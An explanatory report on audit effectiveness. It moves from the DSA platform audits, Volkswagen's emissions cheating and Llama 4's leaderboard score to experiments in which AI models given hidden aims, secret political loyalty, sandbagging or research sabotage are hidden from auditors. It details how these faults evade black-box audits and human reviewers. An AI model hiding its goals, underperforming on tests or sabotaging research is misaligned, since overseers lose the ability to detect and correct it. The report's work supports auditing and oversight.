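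X may have had other reasons for changing auditors. The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and regular rotation can protect independence. Still, only X and AliExpress had switched among the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of reports. One case proves little about motives, but auditors will have noticed that the firm with the harshest findings on risk lost its client. Dyck and colleagues found the same pattern among auditors who exposed fraud in company accounts.

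BDO's decision to withhold its conclusions was predictable because the firm belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that advises auditors to do so in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. The association argues that the Commission may have relevant evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and notes that legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law allows auditors to abstain in this way.

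### AliExpress: no verdict to compare

In the first year, auditors withheld their opinions on risks to society for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG, which audited the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress, recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an extra risk assessment, but gave no opinion on whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce risks.

In June 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had underestimated the risk of illegal products on its site, done too little to punish traders who repeatedly sold them, and used moderation systems that dishonest traders could manipulate.

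A preliminary finding can change once the company has replied. The Commission was also judging results as well as procedures, and KPMG might have passed AliExpress even if it had given an opinion. Albert found that first-year auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. A marketplace could pass that test and still list many dangerous goods.

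The auditors of X and AliExpress failed to give a useful warning in different ways. FTI examined X's advertising archive and wrongly passed it. KPMG had access to AliExpress but gave no verdict on the duty in dispute. Counting only wrong opinions would miss the second failure, although AliExpress users learned no more from KPMG's audit than they would have from a mistaken pass.

Abstentions also make it hard to measure how much DSA auditors miss. The Commission tends to investigate duties it already suspects a platform of breaching, and most auditors now abstain on those duties. Few investigations have finished. KPMG's benchmark counts 15 investigations, of which one had led to a fine and two to binding commitments. FTI's audit of X allows a direct comparison, but it is too unusual to yield a detection rate like the one for company fraud.

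### When access is guaranteed but scope and selection are not

A right of access can help detect misconduct only if an audit takes place. Many employers in New York were never audited because they could decide for themselves that they did not need an audit. Suppose auditors expose 80% of the breaches at the companies they examine, but only a quarter of the companies that should have an audit get one. The overall chance of exposing a breach is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, or lower if the worst offenders are the most likely to opt out. The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission decides which platforms are large enough to need an audit and publishes their names.

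It is harder to stop a company from setting the standard it is audited against, because the company knows its own systems best. PwC could have had full access to Facebook and still given a clean opinion, since it was comparing Facebook's controls with Facebook's description of them. The same could happen under the American state laws that have AI developers write their own safety frameworks. If an auditor checks only whether a developer follows its framework, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. A regulator could prevent this by writing a few tests that every auditor has to run, such as looking for advertisements that users have seen.

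Taking the choice of auditor away from the company, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would have prevented X from switching auditors. The FTC's power to approve and remove Facebook's assessor is a weaker remedy, but it lets the regulator refuse a more lenient replacement. The regulator could also require any new auditor to report whether the company had fixed the problems its predecessor found.

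Auditors can start with evidence that the company did not select, which requires no change in the law. The French researcher found the gaps in X's archive this way. An auditor of an AI developer could collect reports of serious incidents from the developer's customers, then check how many appear in the developer's incident log.

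## When the tested product differs from the one in use: Volkswagen, facial analysis and chatbot rankings

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Plants in Gujarat could similarly run their filters just for audit visits.

### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

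Volkswagen could not sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) had its own approval process. Both agencies relied on laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed, published sequence of speeds.

In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had designed software to detect this sequence. When the speeds matched, the car switched to a mode that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and asthma attacks. On the road it used another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. In 2013 a supervisor approved a change that made the software monitor the steering angle too, because nobody turns the steering wheel when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen later added this feature to cars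 it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

The regulators had full access to the test, but it had almost no chance of exposing the misconduct, and repeating it for every new model did not help.

### Three cars on the road

The researchers whose measurements exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, and it expected American models to prove it because American limits were strict. West Virginia University tested them for about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

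Between March and May 2013 the university's researchers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. They drove each car on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California, and took the Passat on a trip of almost 4,000 km to Seattle and back. They also had the two Volkswagens tested in CARB's laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

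| Car | On the road | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | Within the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads | Not tested |

The study's design made several innocent explanations unlikely. The researchers checked the accuracy of the portable instruments by running them alongside the laboratory's own equipment. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so the cars should have done better on the road than in the laboratory. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

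Thompson and colleagues found a discrepancy but accused nobody. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and warned that their conclusions applied only to those three. Only Volkswagen could say for certain what had caused the discrepancy.

### From discrepancy to admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Their supervisors decided to keep the software secret while appearing to cooperate. In October, employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company announced a voluntary recall. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and Volkswagen kept offering fixes that could not solve the problem it was hiding.

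The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB, hoping to get the models certified without revealing the cheating. At the meeting the next day, an employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. A supervisor formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. Two weeks later, the regulators announced violations involving about 482,000 cars. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the university and the ICCT with raising the first questions. Volkswagen eventually agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

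Threatening to withhold approval did not always get the truth from Volkswagen. In January 2015, CARB had refused to approve the 2016 models with larger diesel engines until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that developed those engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March, Audi employees gave CARB a false assurance, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

West Virginia's researchers had not tested the larger engine, so Audi had no road measurements to explain. In September 2015 the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. After running new tests designed to detect it, the agency accused Volkswagen on 2 November of using it in the larger engine. Volkswagen denied this the same day, but Audi admitted on 19 November that the engine had undisclosed software.

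The power to withhold approval therefore worked best when the regulator also had a measurement that the company could not explain away. The employee who ignored the script also mattered, since Volkswagen might otherwise have held out longer. Two engines are too few to separate these influences, but the case of the larger one shows that a company can still lie to a regulator that uses its strongest power.

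Carder and colleagues later proposed "surprise" test sequences, or ones that regulators change from time to time. They also noted that the EPA had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in 1974 and settled for $120,000. So regulators knew long before 2015 that a manufacturer could design a car around their test.

### Facial analysis: better results on a known test

A company can also improve its results on a known test by making its product better. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than any other group.

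Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
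| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The auditors had no more access than any customer and no power to punish anyone, but they published the companies' names. That seems to have been enough to make three companies fix a fault, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had it. The comparison is weaker than the one in Gujarat because the named companies were not chosen at random. There are also no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they had improved.

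The re-audit cannot show how far the improvement extended beyond these photographs, which were mostly clear, formal portraits. The companies knew from the first audit which groups and which task to work on. They could have lowered the error rate in the table by collecting more varied training data, which would help darker-skinned women generally, or by adjusting the software to suit official portraits, which might not help those women in a badly lit street.

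Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, later added noise, blur and other distortions to photographs and checked whether services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still find the faces. The services generally made more errors with darker-skinned people. Microsoft had almost eliminated its errors on the parliamentary portraits, but this did not mean that its face software worked equally well for everyone. However, finding a face is a different task from guessing a person's gender, so the result does not show that Microsoft's earlier improvement was confined to the test. Repeating the original task with new photographs of the kind customers submit would have settled that more directly.

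### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, publicly ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method then turns millions of votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena that a different version had earned. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the Arena, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

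Meta had partly disclosed the difference. The launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Meta's fine print described that version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and a spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not tell readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

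Yann LeCun made a more serious allegation as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he also criticized how Meta ran its AI work. He was well placed to know what had happened, but he was in a dispute with the company, so internal records would be stronger evidence than his recollection.

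### Picking the best of 27

Meta could also test several versions privately on the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They argue that a company can test many versions and publish only the one with the highest score.

This would inflate the published score even if all the versions were equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so some versions will score too high by chance. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among two equally good versions will be about 6 points too high on average, among 10 about 15, and among 27 about 20.

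Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 could easily be chance. LMArena made this point as a rebuttal, but it also supports the critics' argument, because a company exploits chance differences when it picks the highest score.

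The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote on the published model.

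LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck if the old votes stop counting, but new votes do not correct for a real difference between versions. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, each of which had done well on different internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If that gap was real, private testing helped the company find the version that Arena users liked best. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. But the version that Arena users prefer may not be the most accurate or the safest.

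Training on the Arena's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that this does not prove a gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge.

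Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that any developer could enter as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It also pointed out that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison thought this missed the central problem, because a developer could still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

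LMArena then planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, which would let readers see how many attempts a developer had made. An auditor could also ask an AI developer for every score, since a good safety result means less if the company tested 27 versions and reported one.

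### Checking which model customers get

Auditors who test a model before its release also need to know whether customers later get the same one. Many customers use a model through an API, sending requests over the internet without seeing the model itself. The company that runs it may have compressed it to save money, retrained it or replaced it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical check that needs only the model's answers. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy and to the API. Even an unchanged model gives varied answers, so the auditor compares two sets of answers rather than looking for an exact match. The simplest version counts how many characters are the same at the same positions in two answers, then calculates

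distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy share 30 characters on average, two from the API share 32, and one from the copy and one from the API share 25. The distance is 30 + 32 − (2 × 25) = 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can mix the answers, split them at random thousands of times and recalculate the distance each time. If random splits almost never reach 12, the models probably differ.

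In simulations with about 10 answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected a swap between closely related Llama models about three-quarters of the time. It was weak at detecting one mild form of compression, which stores the model's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each test cost less than a dollar. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per service, chance would account for fewer than one of these. Some services differed from Meta's published model by as much as an entirely different model would. Perplexity failed every test, while Together AI passed all of them. (Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this.)

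A failed test does not establish misconduct. A service might have compressed its model, added a hidden marker to its text or made a programming error. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes of this kind, so customers of the others had little way to find out.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. A separate method that identifies models by their characteristic responses gave broadly similar results. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the result applies only to the answers sampled. A dishonest service that recognised the auditor's prompts could send them to the real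 model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. To avoid being recognised, the auditor would need ordinary customer accounts and prompts that look like normal use.

Cryptography offers a stronger check. A company can publish a digital commitment to one exact set of weights, then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Gao and colleagues considered this impractical for large models, citing a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a faster method, which produced a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is still far too slow for every reply in a conversation, but an auditor could demand proofs for a small random sample, provided that the company had to commit to its answers before learning which ones would be checked.

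Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, but the software changed how the car behaved when it detected a test. Proving that the tested car was identical to the one in use would therefore not have exposed the cheating. A language model that recognised a test could similarly change its behaviour without any change to its weights, so auditors also need to observe it in conditions that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

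### Deception, tuning and ordinary updates

An auditor who finds that the product in use differs from the one tested still has to work out why. Companies update AI models constantly, so some differences will be innocent. The easiest way to check is to keep a copy of the exact version tested. If that copy still gets its old score and the current version does not, the product changed after the audit, and the company's release records should show when and why.

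Ordinary updates should also sometimes make a model safer. If an auditor compares the tested versions of ten models with the versions in use, and the tested version is safer every time, ordinary updates are a poor explanation. Even if each update had a 50% chance of making a model less safe, all ten would do so only once in 1,024 times. The auditor would have good reason to ask for records of the company's internal discussions of those changes, though the pattern would not prove deception, because the company might regularly trade some safety for speed after an audit.

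If the versions are identical, auditors can use questions the developer has never seen to check whether the product was tuned to the test. A model that has learned a general skill should do about as well on the new questions, while one tuned to the test will do worse. Tuning is not dishonest in itself, and the facial-analysis companies were right to fix a fault that auditors had pointed out. It becomes misleading when a company advertises an improvement as general despite knowing that it is narrow.

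Deliberate test recognition can be distinguished from other causes of misleading test results because the product responds to signs of a test that should not affect it. An engineer who suspected that Volkswagen's software used steering to recognise tests could have run a car on the rollers twice at the same speeds, turning the wheel only the second time. If emissions had risen sharply, differences in speed, hills or weather could not have been the cause. An auditor can similarly give an AI model the same task with and without clues that it is being tested.

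Such an experiment shows what the product does, but not always who intended it. At Volkswagen, internal evidence showed that the cheating was deliberate. In 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software was designed purely to beat the test. Other engineers objected, and a supervisor told them to continue and not get caught. In 2012 two supervisors ordered staff to destroy a document that explained how the software worked. An auditor with access to emails and staff could have found some of this years before anyone tested a Jetta on the road around Los Angeles.

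The public evidence about Llama 4 is weaker. Meta entered a different version from the one it released, which goes beyond an ordinary update or tuning of the same product. Unlike Volkswagen, Meta labelled the tested version as experimental, but it presented the score in a way that could easily mislead. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had attributed outsiders' difficulty in reproducing some other results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. An auditor could test that explanation by running the published weights on several services and comparing the scores. To check LeCun's allegation that the team chose different models for different benchmarks, an auditor would need Meta's records of every version it tested and every score it obtained, as well as the messages in which staff decided what to publish.

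## Blind tests of auditors on AI models with planted faults

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditor missed. Economists could estimate the number for company accounts only because Arthur Andersen collapsed. Researchers who work with AI models can measure it directly by training a fault into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and comparing the auditors' conclusions with the planted fault.

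The planted faults resemble two kinds of misconduct. A developer, or someone who works for it, might give a model a hidden aim, such as loyalty to a politician. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities so that it looks safe to release. The researchers worry mostly about models that acquire such faults by accident, which would not be misconduct, but an auditor has to find the fault in either case. The experiments do not test whether an auditor would dare to report a fault, because the organisers want it reported.

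### One hidden aim, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. It used a language model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. This aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions.

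Anthropic later made an open copy of the model using the same three stages of training. The first stage used invented documents that described 52 flaws in reward models. The other two stages gave the copy examples of the behaviour and taught it not to reveal its aim.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams of researchers received the original model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. A fourth team, which could only query the model, failed despite extensive efforts.

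The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. Later versions of the game suggest that the data mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game with a chat window, a search tool for the training data, and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fix on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

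Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the models' odd habits back to the training data. When Anthropic withheld that data, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with those tools. A new tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text raised the success rate to between 12% and 15%, although its translations are sometimes wrong.

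Access to training records should be especially useful to an auditor looking for misconduct. Somebody had to prepare the data or instructions that produced a deliberate fault, while an accidental fault may have no identifiable source in the training data.

A tool may also reveal a model's habits but not the reason for them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On the open copy, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but not the aim behind them. An auditor with that list would know that something was wrong, but not yet whether anyone had intended it.

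### Loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help a particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views. They did it in about 70% of new conversations with such users, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

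Five standard questioning techniques detected nothing when the auditor did not know which politician the models served, even if the auditor knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so a success rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any of the three models. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably tell the loyal models from unaltered ones until it had both the politician's name and the trigger.

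Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained more models on mostly harmless conversations, then had another AI model rate the conversations in random samples of 100 for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven with the worst rating did teach it. When only one in 32 taught it, one of the three with the worst rating did, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

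If such conversations make up one in 32, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they made up one in 1,000, the chance would be only about 10%, and the auditor would need to check about 3,000 conversations to raise it to 95%. An AI monitor could easily read that many. But the check works only if the auditor receives the data the developer actually used, and a developer with something to hide would have a strong motive to supply a cleaner set.

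### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing auditors on one planted fault gives little evidence of how well they would find others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained every model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

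| Tools given to the agent | Access needed | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Queries | 35.5% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | Internals | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best query tool | Queries | 58.0% |
| Chat and the introspection add-on | Weights | 59% |

The best query tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Honesty steering alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful. It worsened the agent's results in this test because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. The last row comes from the separate study of introspection adapters, which used the same models and scoring.

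Sheshadri and colleagues calculated these success rates leniently. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success. A real auditor who made ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon lose people's trust. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old, and a stronger one might do better.

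The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault in. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned them from documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess, using the more effective of two methods. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

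Other experiments have found similar variation. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) compared 61 small models trained in seven ways and found that the more realistic training methods often made a hidden behaviour harder to find with interpretability tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 163 models with planted medical biases, such as a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. All three interpretability tools tested helped an AI auditor find the dosing bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding a bias about age. Without the tools, the auditor did best when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

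An auditor of a real developer does not know how a hidden fault got into the model, so it cannot know whether its chance of finding the fault is closer to 51% or 22%. The chance may also fall outside that range. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training they used to plant faults may leave traces that make those faults easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

### Hidden abilities and false accusations

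The UK AI Security Institute included models without planted faults in its experiment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which a "red team" had trained to hide some of their abilities during tests. A separate team of three or four people had to identify which ones.

After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The auditors relied too much on reading the models' answers, which often looked suspicious even when a model was not hiding abilities.

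The auditors then had another 80 hours and could train the models. This helped them identify the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities every time. However, it sometimes also improved models with no planted fault, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

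An auditor can judge how dangerous a model is from the higher score alone. Looking for misconduct also requires explaining why the first score was lower. Access to the weights was not enough to determine that, but records of how the developer trained the model might be.

Auditors did much better when the fault was overt. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Three of the five models sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to avoid detection. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours.

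The agent alone flagged only one of the three. It had produced about 2,100 test conversations, but it overlooked the clearest evidence against the other two when it wrote its overall report. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying. He already did this job at Anthropic, so an outside auditor might have needed longer.

### Is black-box access insufficient?

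Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before any of these experiments existed, that query access was not enough for a rigorous audit. The failure of one team in the first game, the undetected loyalty and the hidden abilities all support their argument.

*AuditBench* seems to suggest the opposite, since its best query tool beat all the interpretability tools in the original comparison. Tools that need deeper access have since caught up. The introspection add-on does about as well as the query tool overall. An improved form of honesty steering, described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 83% to 87% for the best query tool. But matching the query tool does not make a tool sufficient, since both the query tool and the add-on missed about four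 behaviours in ten across the whole benchmark, even with ten guesses.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than queries. The experiments suggest that queries can be enough when a fault shows up in ordinary conversation. With chat alone, for example, the *AuditBench* agent nearly always identified models that withheld information from users who might harm animals. The experiments also suggest that queries are much weaker when a fault appears only in a situation that the auditor has no reason to try, as with the politician. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a way to bring out such faults without knowing what triggers them. It requires retraining a small part of the model, and nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods.

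Casper and colleagues were therefore right that auditors need more than queries, but access to the weights often helps less than one might expect. The clearest gains came from training data, which they classed separately as "outside-the-box" access. A law that guaranteed auditors the weights but not the training records could deny them the more useful evidence.

A law that guaranteed only "black-box access" would also need to define the term. The best query tool in *AuditBench* has to control exactly how text enters the model, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. To support it, the developer would have to provide a special interface, even though the auditor would never see the weights.

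### Advantages a real auditor would not have

The organisers of these experiments gave the auditors the right model, whereas a dishonest developer could substitute another. The organisers also had no reason to delay the audit or dispute its findings. The auditors usually knew that the model had a planted fault, or that there was a good chance of one, whereas a real auditor who finds nothing in the first week may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to find.

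The tests have also involved few human auditors. Four teams played the first game, one team looked for hidden abilities, and one person looked for saboteurs. Researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times with AI agents, but the agents fail in ways that people do not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Their success rates are therefore a better guide to which tools help than to how often a human team would succeed.

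### Doctored research records

An auditor looking for misconduct may have to judge whether a company's research was honest, as well as find strange models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this, in which a human researcher stood in for an AI system that secretly undermines safety research.

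The researcher carried out 10 small projects honestly, then repeated them, aiming to reach a false conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Each record contained the final report, the code, the results and a log of file changes and commands. Twenty-five auditors with AI assistance carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes of working time for each audit and could rerun any experiment.

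The human auditors did little better than chance. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They fully identified only 17% of the individual acts of sabotage. The best AI auditors reached 73% to 74% on the first measure without being able to run experiments, but there were too few records to be sure they were better than the human auditors.

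If the human auditors had made an accusation whenever they put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. At those rates, auditors checking 100 developers, 20 of them guilty, would accuse about 10 guilty developers and 25 innocent ones. A clean report would lower the probability that a developer was guilty only from 20% to 15%.

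One difficulty was that honest research also contains mistakes, dead ends and questionable choices. Unexpected results were also a weak clue, because researchers who tried to predict the outcomes of six of the honest projects were fully right only about 40% of the time.

More auditors would have helped, because they noticed different things. With half credit for a partly correct diagnosis, a single auditor scored 22% on average, while taking the best answer from everyone who examined each record gave a score of 47%. Still, 13 of the 33 acts of sabotage were not fully diagnosed by any person or AI model.

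These auditors had a complete log that the saboteur could not edit, which a company might not provide. But they had no emails, nobody to interview, and only ninety minutes, which is very short for an audit. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how often a well-equipped team would catch a dishonest company, but it shows that auditors can perform close to chance even with complete technical records.

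### How to test an audit of a company

No published experiment seems to have examined whether auditors can find a withheld test result or an undeclared training run.

An independent referee would recruit several developers and draw lots to decide which would plant a fault. At one company, a few employees might carry out a training run and leave it off the list given to the auditor. At another, they might remove an unfavourable result from the safety file. The referee would keep a sealed description of each fault and reveal it before anyone relied on the audit.

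Some companies would plant nothing, and others would plant an honest error, such as a training run that an employee forgot to declare, to see whether the auditors could tell it from misconduct. The auditors would know that such tests take place, but not when or where.

The referee could also randomly assign auditors to three levels of access. One group would see only the model, a second would also see documents and computing logs, and a third could also interview staff and get bills directly from the cloud company. For each planted fault, the referee would record whether the auditor had access to the evidence, whether the auditor found it and whether it appeared in the final report. This would give a separate estimate for each part of the exposure probability.

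The main obstacle is the small number of possible trials. If auditors found 10 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and there are fewer than 20 leading AI developers. Researchers could run more trials by creating a realistic archive of an invented company, with emails, logs and invoices. They could plant different faults in many versions of the archive and give each version to several audit teams. A few live tests could then show whether the archive results also apply in a working company.

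Auditors in a live test might find real misconduct. The developer would have to agree beforehand to let the auditors report it, and a developer with something to hide would probably not volunteer. The employees who planted a fault would also have less reason to lie convincingly than people whose jobs depended on it, so even a good test would probably overestimate how often auditors detect real misconduct.

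## METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026

From August to October 2026, a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team had not set out to look for misconduct, but Anthropic let it read a private version of a report the company had also published, and the two versions differed on an important point. The case therefore shows some of what an outsider can learn inside a real company, although nobody has a full list of what there was to find, so we can't tell what METR missed.

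METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it investigated the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill language model use.

### From reading a report to a desk in the office

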